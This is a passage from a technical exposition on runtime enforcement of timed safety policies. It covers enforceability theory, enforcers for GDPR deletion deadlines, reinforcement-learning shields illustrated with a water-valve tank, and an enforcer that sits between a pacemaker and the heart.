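The program with the clock variable is enough for $P_1$. It makes one comparison per login, so it always reaches a decision, and it never rejects a *tick* or a *fail*. It is sound because every violation of $P_1$ contains a *login* three or fewer ticks after a *fail*, and the program rejects that *login*. It is transparent because it rejects nothing else. It also accepts the empty trace.

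For $P_2$, suppose that a suitable program exists.

1. The trace *request tick tick tick* obeys $P_2$, since a *deliver* may still come before the next tick. By the third condition, the program accepts it.
2. The next action may be another *tick*. Ticks are observable-only, so by the second condition the program accepts that as well.
3. The trace *request tick tick tick tick* violates $P_2$, so the program has let a violation through. This contradicts the third condition.

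Intervening earlier does not help, because the system may still deliver in time until the fourth tick occurs, and by then it is too late to intervene. An enforcer that denied every *request* would prevent every violation, but it would also deny requests that the system would have answered in time. If it terminated the system after the third tick, it would cut off traces in which the *deliver* comes just before the fourth.

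A monitor can still report the missed deadline. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes monitors that run inside an operating system's kernel and handle rules of this kind, such as one requiring a file to be closed within a set time after it is opened. The monitor stores the absolute deadline for each open file. Its verdict is "pending" until the file is closed or the deadline passes. If the deadline passes first, the verdict permanently becomes "violated".

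### Safety when some actions cannot be blocked

$P_2$ meets the ordinary definition of safety, since no continuation can repair *request tick tick tick tick*. That definition takes no account of which action completes the violation. The generalised version by Basin and colleagues does. Let $U$ be the set of traces that can occur and $O$ the set of observable-only actions. As before, $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$. A policy $P$ is $(U,O)$-safety if

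$$\forall\sigma\in U:\ \sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i:\ \sigma_i\text{ does not end in an action from }O\ \text{ and }\ \forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P\cap U.$$

Every violating trace must therefore have an irreparable prefix that does not end in an observable-only action. If $O$ is empty and $U$ contains all finite and infinite traces, this is the ordinary definition of safety, applied to both. Schneider's result that monitors can enforce only safety properties applies to this special case.

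A trace that violates $P_1$ has such a prefix, ending with the early *login*. The trace *request tick tick tick tick* violates $P_2$ but has no such prefix. Its only prefixes that do not end in a *tick* are the empty trace and *request*, and a later *deliver* can still make either of them part of a compliant trace.

The definition also shows that only some minimum gaps are enforceable. An enforcer that can only deny actions can enforce a minimum gap when the later of the two actions is controllable. The reverse rule, "no *fail* for 3 time units after a *login*", is also a minimum gap, but its violations end in a *fail*, which the enforcer cannot prevent.

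Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold, provided that a program can recognise the finite traces in $U$:

1. The policy is $(U,O)$-safety.
2. A program can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some compliant trace.
3. The empty trace obeys the policy.

Schneider's conditions were necessary but not sufficient. These are both, so they also guarantee that an enforcer exists.

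### Deciding whether a policy is enforceable

A policy given as a deterministic finite automaton is unenforceable if the automaton can reach a state in which an observable-only action would lead to rejection. In the automaton for $P_1$, every state has transitions for *tick* and *fail*. The automaton for $P_2$ also has five states, but the last, reached when three ticks have passed since the oldest unanswered request, has no transition for *tick*.

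The problem is harder in general because an automaton may be nondeterministic, so the same action can lead to several possible next states. The problem's difficulty depends on the language of the policy.

| Policy given as | Deciding enforceability |
|---|---|
| finite automaton (regular languages) | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| MTL formula over whole-number time | EXPSPACE-complete |
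| pushdown automaton (context-free languages) | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. The jump in complexity from LTL to MTL comes from MTL's compact time bounds. The bound 3,000 fits in twelve bits, but the translation into LTL copies part of the formula for each of the 3,000 ticks.

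A computer can easily handle the 3,002 states that a single gap needs in this worst case. Tracking two independent gaps in one automaton can need about nine million states, while two separate monitors need only 3,002 each.

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, so it can remember an unlimited number of past actions. Basin and colleagues give the example of a system that must undo all its actions in reverse order after a *fail*. If the enforcer can block a *fail*, this policy is enforceable. If it can only observe one, the policy is not enforceable, because a second *fail* may arrive halfway through the undoing and the enforcer cannot prevent it. People can work out by hand whether a policy like this is enforceable, but no algorithm can do so for every pushdown automaton. Any such algorithm would also decide whether a context-free grammar generates all strings, which is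 known to be impossible.

When an MTL policy is enforceable, the same construction produces the enforcer. At each action, the enforcer advances its automaton by the number of ticks since the last action, then by the action itself. It blocks the action if the trace could no longer comply from any remaining state.

### Causing the missing action

$P_2$ becomes enforceable if the enforcer can produce the *deliver* itself. Later work therefore lets enforcers cause events as well as prevent them. An event is suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it, causable if the enforcer can make it happen, and observable-only if it can do neither. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) introduced enforcers with both powers for metric first-order temporal logic, which extends MTL with event parameters and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

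The main examples come from the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. When a user asks a company to erase personal data, the company must do so within 30 days. With $c$ for the category, $d$ for the data and $u$ for the user, and with days as the time unit, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\forall c,d,u:\ \textit{deletion\_request}(c,d,u)\to\mathsf{F}_{\le 30}\,\textit{delete}(c,d,u)\big).$$

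This formula has the same shape as $P_2$. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that can enforce it. WhyEnf can respond to events, and it can also act just before each clock tick, even if no events occur. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt described such enforcers in 2016, but only for rules whose events carry no data. WhyEnf was the first to enforce first-order rules this way. Suppose a user requests deletion on day 10. WhyEnf stores an obligation to delete the data within 30 days. At the end of day 11, it reduces the remaining time to 29 days, and so on. If the system deletes the data itself, the obligation disappears. Otherwise, no time remains on day 40, and WhyEnf causes the deletion just before the clock advances.

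Because it waits until the last moment, WhyEnf does not interfere with a system that would have complied late but in time. The approach also requires a fast enough enforcer. The interval $t$ between two ticks must satisfy

$$t>\delta_S+2\,\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E}+\delta_E,$$

where $\delta_S$ is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, $\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E}$ is the longest time a message takes in one direction, and $\delta_E$ is the longest time the enforcer needs for a decision. The condition leaves no room for a deletion that fails and needs a second attempt.

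Four of the rules that Hublet, Lima and colleagues studied show that enforcement depends heavily on which events the enforcer can suppress or cause. In their setting, the enforcer can suppress the use of data and cause its deletion.

| Rule | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| Use data only after consent or on another legal ground | suppress the use |
| Delete data within 30 days of a request | cause the deletion on the last day |
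| Delete all collected data eventually | cause the deletion after a period that an engineer chooses |
| Collect only data that the system eventually uses | nothing |

The third rule is a liveness property. The enforcer is sound for it but not transparent, because the chosen period may end before the system would have deleted the data on its own. To enforce the fourth rule, the enforcer would have to block all collection or make the system use the data, and it can do neither.

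This later work uses "enforceable" in a weaker sense that requires only a sound enforcer. It calls policies that also allow a transparent enforcer "transparently enforceable". In the weaker sense, $P_2$ is enforceable even if nobody can cause a *deliver*, because the enforcer may suppress every *request*.

Developers must also build these powers into the system. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) explain that data use is suppressable if the system requests permission from the enforcer each time, and that erasure is causable if the system lets the enforcer erase particular items from its database. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) covers how events in the formula are connected to actions in the program. If the program can delete or use data without reporting it, the guarantees do not cover those actions.

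### Speed

WhyEnf's developers replayed a real log of about 5,600 events spanning 515 days at increasing speeds, with one day as the time unit, to find the highest speed at which the tool still finished its work before the next simulated day. On a laptop processor, WhyEnf handled the six enforceable rules at an average of at least 51 events per second, and its slowest response took 96 milliseconds. For the deletion rule alone, it reached about 600 events per second.

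*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnfGuard, a successor to WhyEnf that also supports counting, averages and user-written Python functions. EnfGuard can express all 39 policies in six benchmarks, while WhyEnf can express 17, and it enforced 38 of them in real time. It processed 20 to 200 events per second for policies that require it to count frequently or cause many events, and about 1,000 to 14,000 for simpler ones. On a formula that combines several GDPR rules, EnfGuard processed 810 events per second and WhyEnf 25. The 2022 tool EnfPoly is up to four times faster than EnfGuard on the GDPR rules it supports, but it handles only policies about the past and can express 7 of the 39.

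These speeds are enough for deadlines in days, but would not be for a deadline on a clock with 1,000 ticks a second. The enforcer would have to finish within a millisecond, and EnfGuard's slowest response in each test took at least 2 milliseconds. Minimum gaps are less demanding because the enforcer can do nothing at each tick and compare two timestamps when someone tries to log in. A slow check only delays the login slightly.

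*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which checks language-model agents' actions against rules about earlier events before the actions take effect. Its Datalog-based rule language has no built-in notion of time, so anyone who wants a rate limit or a deadline has to store and compare timestamps by hand. The paper proposes operators from metric first-order temporal logic as a future extension.

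## A water valve that must hold its position for three seconds

An enforcer can deny an early login without causing any other violation. Holding a valve in position for three seconds is harder because water keeps flowing during that time. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use such a valve in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to explain how shields for reinforcement learners work.

The valve controls the inflow of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While it is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. A reinforcement learner sets the valve to "open" or "close" once a second and must learn by trial and error how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear,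 the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The LTL formula for these rules has four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(\textit{level}>0)\\
\land\;&\mathsf{G}(\textit{level}<100)\\
\land\;&\mathsf{G}\big((\textit{open}\land\mathsf{X}\,\textit{close})\to\mathsf{XX}\,\textit{close}\land\mathsf{XXX}\,\textit{close}\big)\\
\land\;&\mathsf{G}\big((\textit{close}\land\mathsf{X}\,\textit{open})\to\mathsf{XX}\,\textit{open}\land\mathsf{XXX}\,\textit{open}\big)
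\end{aligned}$$

Read aloud, they are:

- The level is always above 0 litres.
- The level is always below 100 litres.
- Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.
- Whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it stays open for the two steps after that.

The last two parts require a minimum gap between switches. Plain LTL is enough here because the controller acts exactly once a second, so each "next" stands for one second and the login rule's rounding problem does not arise.

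### Why checking the next action is not enough

Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the tank holds 94 litres. Opening the valve violates none of the four parts, so an enforcer that checks only the next action allows it. The valve must then stay open for three seconds. If the inflow is at its maximum and nobody draws water, the level rises by 2 litres a second.

| Seconds since opening | Opened at 93 litres | Opened at 94 litres |
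|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 94 |
| 1 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 97 | 98 |
| 3 | 99 | 100 (violation) |

If the tank holds 98 litres two seconds after the valve opens, the enforcer has no safe option left. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open may fill the tank to 100 litres. The enforcer had to block the opening two seconds earlier. In whole litres, 93 is the highest level at which opening is safe, since $93+3\cdot 2=99$.

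The same calculation gives a lower limit for closing. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank has no inflow and may lose 3 litres. A tank holding 4 litres would still have at least 1 left, but one holding 3 could run empty, so the shield must block closing whenever the tank holds less than 4 litres.

The water level is observable-only, since the enforcer can measure it but cannot stop the last litre from flowing in. No enforcer for the tank can therefore be both sound and transparent, by the same argument that ruled out an enforcer for the delivery deadline. If the valve opens at 94 litres while someone is drawing water for a bath, the level may never reach 100, and a shield that blocks the opening changes a trace that would have obeyed the rule. Shields give up transparency in such cases to remain sound.

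### Building the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training begins, in five steps.

1. **Translate the formula into a safety automaton.** For the three-second rule it needs six states, which record the valve's setting and how long the valve has had it: open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. Only in the two "three or more" states may the valve switch.
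2. **Write an abstraction of the environment.** This is a simplified model that contains only what matters for safety. For the tank it has 100 states, one for each whole litre. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by 1. The abstraction contains no probabilities and no heater.
3. **Combine the two into a game.** A state of the game pairs a water level with a state of the valve, which gives $6\times 100=600$ combinations. In each round, a player called the environment picks the next level from those that the abstraction permits, and a player called the system picks the valve setting. The system loses if the game reaches an error state, which stands for any violation of the formula. One more state, called paradise, stands for anything the abstraction rules out, and there the system wins automatically. This makes 602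 states.
4. **Compute the winning region $W$.** It contains every state from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
5. **Read off the allowed actions.** In game state $g$ with observed level $l$, the shield allows the set $\{a\mid\delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$, where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

Step 4 builds a list of losing states by working backwards from the error state. On each pass, the algorithm adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a state already on the list, whatever action the system takes. It stops when a pass adds no new states.

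For example, a tank with 1 litre whose valve has been closed for two seconds is in a losing state, because opening the valve breaks the three-second rule and keeping it closed may empty the tank. A tank with 2 litres whose valve has been closed for one second is also in a losing state, because the valve has to stay closed and the level may drop to 1. A tank with 3 litres whose valve has been open for three seconds is still in a winning state, because the valve can stay open, but the shield blocks closing it because that would lead to the losing state with 2 litres.

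When the valve has kept its setting for three seconds or more, the shield's decision depends on the level.

| Valve is now | Must open or stay open | Free choice | Must close or stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 litre | 2–93 litres | 94–99 litres |
| open | 1–3 litres | 4–97 litres | 98–99 litres |

In the other four valve states, the shield allows only the current setting. Since the controller must choose one of two settings every second, blocking one forces the other. For example, with 1 litre left and the valve free to switch, blocking "close" makes the valve open. A shield can therefore enforce some deadlines that an enforcer that can only deny actions cannot.

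In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review for *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that the backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. They report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, although realistic applications may need far more. Leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater, keeps the graph small.

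### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and that they interfere as little as possible.

Correctness means the shield is sound and always leaves the learner at least one action. From any state in $W$, some action leads to another state in $W$ whatever the environment does, so a shield that starts in $W$ never runs out of safe actions. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions, so it holds for an untrained neural network as well as a finished policy.

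Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to, given the abstraction. If the shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres, the abstraction permits some sequence of levels that leads from this opening to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that is consistent with everything observed so far and gives every such sequence a positive probability. Allowing the opening in that environment would put the learner at some risk of a violation, whatever it did afterwards.

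This makes the guarantee only as good as the abstraction. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres a second, the limit for opening would drop from 93 litres to 84, and the shield would block many harmless openings. Underestimating the inflow is worse. If a new pump delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow opening at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

Once the tank does something that the abstraction rules out, the game enters the paradise state and counts as won, so the shield as constructed blocks nothing from then on. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking for a car or landing for a drone. They also point out that a shield cannot correct bad inputs. A shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" still can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

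### Repairing a wrong model

A shield with a separate check on its assumptions can at least detect that its model is wrong. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write the assumptions about the environment as temporal-logic formulas, alongside the controller's rules. A monitor checks the assumptions while the system runs. If one fails, the system pauses, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. If no controller could then obey all the rules, the program weakens the rules as well. A synthesis tool then builds a new shield from the revised assumptions and rules.

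One of the test cases used by Georgescu and colleagues is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run in the step after the water is high, and it must be off in the step after methane appears, because pumping could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. They trained learners under this assumption and then tested them in a mine where it was false. A fixed shield that enforced both rules succeeded in every training run but in none of the test runs. The repaired shield succeeded in all of them, and the learner's reward was almost the same (−765 on average, against −747 with the fixed shield).

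The second test used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before it runs out of oxygen. The model assumed that the submarine used oxygen at a constant rate, but in the test the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to a certain level. The fixed shield again failed in every run, while the repaired one always succeeded.

"Success" in these tests means obeying the repaired rules. Those rules require pumping at high water only if there is no methane, so a mine full of methane may flood without counting as a failure. This priority is sensible, but a program set it while the system was running. Repairing a long specification can also be slow, and may be too slow for a valve that has three seconds to act.

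### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

A preemptive shield acts before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield acts after the learner chooses, by replacing the choice if it is unsafe. For the tank, both have the same effect on the valve, because blocking one of two settings leaves only the other. They differ when several safe actions remain, as with a car that can steer in eight directions.

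With a preemptive shield, the learner chooses among the safe actions, and it has more information about the reward than the shield does. However, the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer and colleagues note that popular algorithms such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation have versions that do this, using a technique called action masking.

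A post-posed shield works with any learner, including one that has finished training and whose policy is fixed. But it has to pick the replacement action without information about which one earns the most reward. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and chooses another action only if none on the list is safe.

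Overriding also raises the question of what the learner should conclude about the action that it chose but the shield did not carry out. Suppose the learner chooses "close" at 3 litres and the shield opens the valve instead. The learner can credit the resulting reward to "open", which is what actually happened. For "close", Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- **Punish it.** The learner records a negative reward for "close" at 3 litres and gradually learns to avoid it, without ever having run the tank dry. Nothing guarantees that it stops choosing it altogether.
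- **Give it the same reward as the replacement.** The learner then finds that "close" works as well as "open" at 3 litres, because both open the valve. It never learns to avoid "close", and its final policy may contain many unsafe choices.

With either option, the shield must stay on after training. A policy that has kept the tank safe for a million steps may have done so only because the shield kept correcting it. Without the shield, the same policy may close the valve at 3 litres on the first day.

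A ranking also speeds up learning, because the learner can update its estimate for every rejected action in the same step. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, it makes four updates, one for each of the three and one for the replacement.

### Why the learner must see the shield's state

Many learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, given enough time. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield. They treat the shield and the environment as one larger Markov decision process, whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. To the learner, this is an ordinary environment in which some actions are missing or have unexpected effects.

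The argument requires that the learner observes the shield's state. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and the learner chooses "close". The valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, but the shield keeps it open if only one second has passed. A learner that observes only the water level and the valve's setting cannot distinguish these cases, so the same action in what looks like the same state can have different effects. The learner's problem is then no longer a Markov decision process, and the proofs do not cover it. Adding the six valve states to the learner's input solves this.

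When the shield has to choose a replacement action itself, it may pick at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. A rule that depends only on the present state, such as "never hit a wall", may need no memory, in which case the learner needs to see only the environment.

Convergence alone does not show that the shielded learner learns a good policy, since a shield could block the best safe behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this doesn't happen if the shield blocks only what it must. The proof is for safety filters, which are similar to shields but usually work with continuous quantities such as position and speed. If the filter stays on during and after training, any policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns, together with the filter, as much as the best policy that never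 causes a failure. The proof assumes the second option above, in which the learner treats the replacement action's reward as the reward of its own choice. Punishment is therefore unnecessary, at least in the long run.

Oh and colleagues stress that the learner need not know that the filter exists. This is compatible with the requirement that the learner must see the shield's state, because their filter has no memory and decides from the environment's present state alone. For the tank, that state would have to include the time since the last switch, so the learner would see it anyway. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes, and it compares the result only with other safe policies, although a learner that may break the rules can sometimes get more reward.

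### Effects on learning in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in small simulations, which are now mainly of historical interest. Building a shield took less than a second for the tank and at most two seconds for the grid worlds and the car.

| Task | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-water tank | water level, three seconds between switches | learners with and without a shield reached the optimum, but those with a shield did so much sooner |
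| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes, at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | no violations, and faster learning with a shield |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | only one of the four shielded variants found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | the shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the other still crashed at the end of training |
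| *Seaquest* | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers on board | no violations, and the same performance as without a shield |

Unlike the valve rule, which sets a minimum time in a state, the bomb rule sets a maximum. The bomb rule can be written as $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\textit{bomb}\land\mathsf{X}\,\textit{bomb}\land\mathsf{XX}\,\textit{bomb})$, which forbids three consecutive steps on a bomb. The shield can enforce this rule because the robot's moves are controllable. On the robot's second consecutive step on a bomb, the shield allows only moves that lead off it.

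On the larger grid, the variant that found the best path used a ranking of three actions and no punishment. The variants that used punishment or ranked only one action ended up with a longer path. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a learner with large penalties and no shield. It broke the rules during training and never reached the highest reward.

In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen supply and number of divers directly from the simulator, all of which a real submarine would have to measure. For the 2018 conference version, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced this game with a small version of *Pac-Man*, in which the shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode.

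A shield speeds up learning most when obeying the rule is the hard part of the task. Könighofer and colleagues tested two delivery drones on a grid, one controlled by the learner and the other modelled as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shield prevented every collision, so the learner only had to find the way to its target, which took a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed. Both learners earned similar rewards in the end. A simulated car studied by Oh and colleagues showed the same pattern. When the task rewarded fast driving close to a wall, the car committed no violations with their strictest filter and learned much faster. When the car only had to reach a goal, often by a route without obstacles, the filter made less difference.

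Research on action masking outside safety supports the same conclusion. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a learner that must move items through a storage buffer with as few colour changes as possible. It needed 500,000 steps to earn any positive reward without masks, but did so from the first episode with a mask that removed only the impossible actions. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) cites a proof that masking preserves the convergence of policy-gradient methods, which gradually adjust a policy to increase reward. It argues against encoding permissibility in the reward instead, because whether an action is permitted is fixed while rewards vary by chance, and a learner that receives both as a single number has to infer which actions are permitted from noisy data.

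Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states may help an agent learn its task better, and that a strict shield can keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. In a second drone experiment, with gusts of wind between buildings, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone into a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a small probability of a crash led to faster learning and higher rewards than either the strict shield or no shield.

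### Shields for liveness

The tank's formula is a safety property. Suppose the engineers also require the valve to close infinitely often. This requirement, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{close}$, is a liveness property, and no shield can guarantee it together with the other rules. In the worst case, 1 litre a second flows in and 1 litre flows out, so the level never rises while the valve is open. Each closure lowers it by up to 3 litres, so the tank eventually empties.

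The rule becomes enforceable only with a further assumption, for example that the level always rises eventually while the valve stays open. Georgescu and colleagues had the same problem with the mine pump when they required that high water always recedes eventually. Methane might be present forever, which would prevent the pump from ever running, so they had to assume that periods of at least two steps without methane keep recurring. Their synthesis tool exposed the gap before the system ran because it can detect when no controller satisfies a specification.

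Even when a suitable controller exists, a shield that only blocks actions can keep a goal within reach but cannot make the learner achieve it. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone must reach its destination, and a shield can block any flight path that would drain the battery too early. This is enough if the learner keeps exploring and so eventually tries every allowed action. Georgescu and colleagues' shields also keep the required event possible without enforcing it, so a learner that gets more reward by waiting may wait forever.

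The shield has to intervene at some point to enforce the event, and any point may be too early, as with the eventual deletion of data. For the same reason, no most permissive shield exists for such a rule. A shield that allows 10 seconds of waiting is correct, as is one that allows 11 or any other number. A shield that allows all of these delays also allows the learner to wait forever. For safety properties, by contrast, the shield can allow every action that stays within the winning region.

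Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, avoid choosing a fixed moment by increasing the pressure gradually. Their shield works with policies that assign a probability to each action. Before the system runs, an algorithm sorts some of the actions into three categories:

- actions that the learner must never take;
- actions that it may take only finitely often;
- groups of actions from which it must keep choosing, if it keeps getting the opportunity.

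For each group in the last category, the shield counts how many opportunities the learner has missed since it last took an action from that group. If the learner would take such an action with probability $p$ and has missed $n$ opportunities, the shield raises $p$ to $p+\gamma n$, where $\gamma$ sets how much each missed opportunity adds, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold $\theta$ or below, so that the learner cannot keep avoiding the required action by chance.

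Suppose a tank's valve is free to close, but the learner closes it with a probability of only 5% each second. With $\gamma=0.1$, the probability of closing rises to $(0.05+1)/(1+1)$, or about 53%, after 10 missed opportunities. After 85, the probability of leaving the valve open is down to 10%. If $\theta$ is also 0.1, the shield removes the option to leave it open, and the valve closes.

Anand and colleagues prove that every run from the winning region then satisfies the rule, provided the shield has an accurate graph of the environment's possible transitions. A small $\gamma$ changes the learner's behaviour only slightly, while a large one enforces the rule more often but reduces reward. In their grid worlds, reward fell more when the robot had to visit a place far from where it earned reward. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the system runs, for example to send a robot to a safe zone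 quickly after an alarm.

They also tested the method on a simulated moon landing, where its guarantee does not hold. The learner could land softly but had not learned to aim for the landing pad. The shield used a crude 60×60 grid that left out the lander's speed and angle. In 200 runs, the lander reached the pad 87% of the time with this shield, 31% with one that only blocked unsafe actions, and 10.5% with none.

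Engineers who can name a deadline do not need this method, because a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The valve must close within 60 seconds of opening" only requires a larger automaton, which counts up to 60 seconds for an open valve instead of 3. The ordinary construction then produces a shield, provided that the tank gains at least 3 litres within those 60 seconds to make up for what it may lose in the three seconds after the valve closes. This is a stronger assumption than the one needed without a deadline, which is that the level eventually rises while the valve is open.

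## A pacemaker that must not pace too soon or too late

A pacemaker treats a heart that beats too slowly by sensing its natural electrical pulses and sending a pulse of its own, called a pace, when one fails to come. Pacing too soon can drive the heart too fast and pacing too late leaves it too slow, so the pacemaker has to obey both a minimum gap and a deadline.

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, place an enforcer between the heart and the pacemaker. They cite recalls of pacemakers with faulty software and argue that checking every behaviour in advance is unrealistic. One model checker could handle models of the heart's conduction system with at most 16 cells, and a real heart can change its rhythm at random. The enforcer corrects the pacemaker only when it breaks one of a few "life or death" rules.

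### Four signals and five rules

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles. Four signals pass between heart and pacemaker, and each is either on or off at any moment:

- AS (atrial sense): the atria have contracted naturally.
- VS (ventricular sense): the ventricles have contracted naturally.
- AP (atrial pace): the pacemaker stimulates the atria.
- VP (ventricular pace): the pacemaker stimulates the ventricles.

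AS and VS are the pacemaker's inputs, and AP and VP are its outputs. An atrial event is either AS or AP, and a ventricular event is either VS or VP. The rules P1 to P5 (unrelated to $P_1$ and $P_2$ in the login example) use four time limits that a doctor sets for each patient.

| Rule | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | AP and VP never occur together | exclusion |
| P2 | a ventricular event follows each atrial event within the time AVI | deadline |
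| P3 | an atrial event follows each ventricular event within the time AEI | deadline |
| P4 | after a ventricular event, the next one comes only after the time URI | minimum gap |
| P5 | after a ventricular event, the next one comes within the time LRI | deadline |

If URI is 500 milliseconds and LRI is 1,000, P4 and P5 together keep the heart between 60 and 120 beats a minute.

As written, P4 also forbids an early natural beat, which no enforcer can prevent. Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, gives a version that restricts only VP, allowing a pace after any ventricular event only once URI has passed. This version is enforceable because the action it restricts is always controllable, and the examples below use it.

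### An automaton with an integer clock

In the login example, a tick was a separate action, and any number of other actions could occur between two ticks. Here each tick is a round in which the heart, enforcer and pacemaker each run once. Each step of the trace therefore gives the values of all four signals at one tick, even if all are off.

Pinisetty and colleagues write the rules as discrete timed automata, which are finite automata with integer clocks. Like the clock variable in the login example, each clock counts ticks, and transitions can test it or reset it to 0.

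The automaton for P4 needs one clock, $v$, which counts the ticks since the last ventricular event. Setting URI to 3 ticks for illustration gives these transitions.

| Location | Signals at this tick | Condition | Next location |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | neither VS nor VP | none | start |
| start | VS or VP | none | counting, reset $v$ |
| counting | neither VS nor VP | none | counting |
| counting | VS without VP | none | counting, reset $v$ |
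| counting | VP | $v\ge 3$ | counting, reset $v$ |
| counting | VP | $v<3$ | violation |

Since every step takes one tick, the same rule in LTL is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{VP}\to\neg\mathsf{Y}\,\mathsf{P}^{\le 1}(\textit{VS}\lor\textit{VP}))$, which forbids a pace one or two steps after a ventricular event.

Suppose the heart beats naturally at tick 2 and a faulty pacemaker then paces at ticks 4, 5 and 6.

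| Tick | VS from the heart | VP from the pacemaker | $v$ | VP to the heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | not in use | off |
| 2 | on | off | not in use | off |
| 3 | off | off | 1 | off |
| 4 | off | on | 2 | **off (blocked)** |
| 5 | off | on | 3 | on |
| 6 | off | on | 1 | **off (blocked)** |
| 7 | off | off | 2 | off |

The automaton reads the signals after the enforcer has edited them, so the blocked pace at tick 4 does not restart the clock. The enforcer does not store the blocked pace for later, so the heart receives a pace at tick 5 only because the pacemaker sends another one.

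### Editing inputs and then outputs

In each tick, the enforcer carries out four steps:

1. It reads AS and VS and checks them against a copy of the automaton that ignores outputs. If these inputs can still be part of a compliant trace, it forwards them to the pacemaker. Otherwise it replaces them with inputs that can.
2. It runs the pacemaker once on the resulting inputs and reads AP and VP.
3. It checks inputs and outputs together. If the trace can still comply, it forwards the outputs. Otherwise it replaces them.
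4. It releases the result to the heart and advances the automaton.

The enforcer has to edit the inputs first because the pacemaker's outputs depend on them. For many rules, this step never changes anything. P2, for example, allows every input, so the tool that generates the enforcer's code removes the step. Editing inputs is more useful elsewhere. If a driver presses the brake and the cruise-control button together, an enforcer can pass on the brake signal and drop the cruise-control signal. It can also suppress false inputs from an attacker.

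All four steps must finish within the same tick. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier version of the method, without clocks, that already rules out halting the system or delaying its reaction. The heart keeps changing while an enforcer waits, so a pace that was right at one tick may be dangerous 50 ticks later. So the enforcer can't buffer actions until the whole trace is valid, as some edit automata do. It can only switch signals on or off in the current tick.

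The definition of transparency is also stricter than usual, because it still applies after a first violation. The enforcer must forward every signal compatible with the trace it has released so far, so after blocking the pace at tick 4, it must let the one at tick 5 through.

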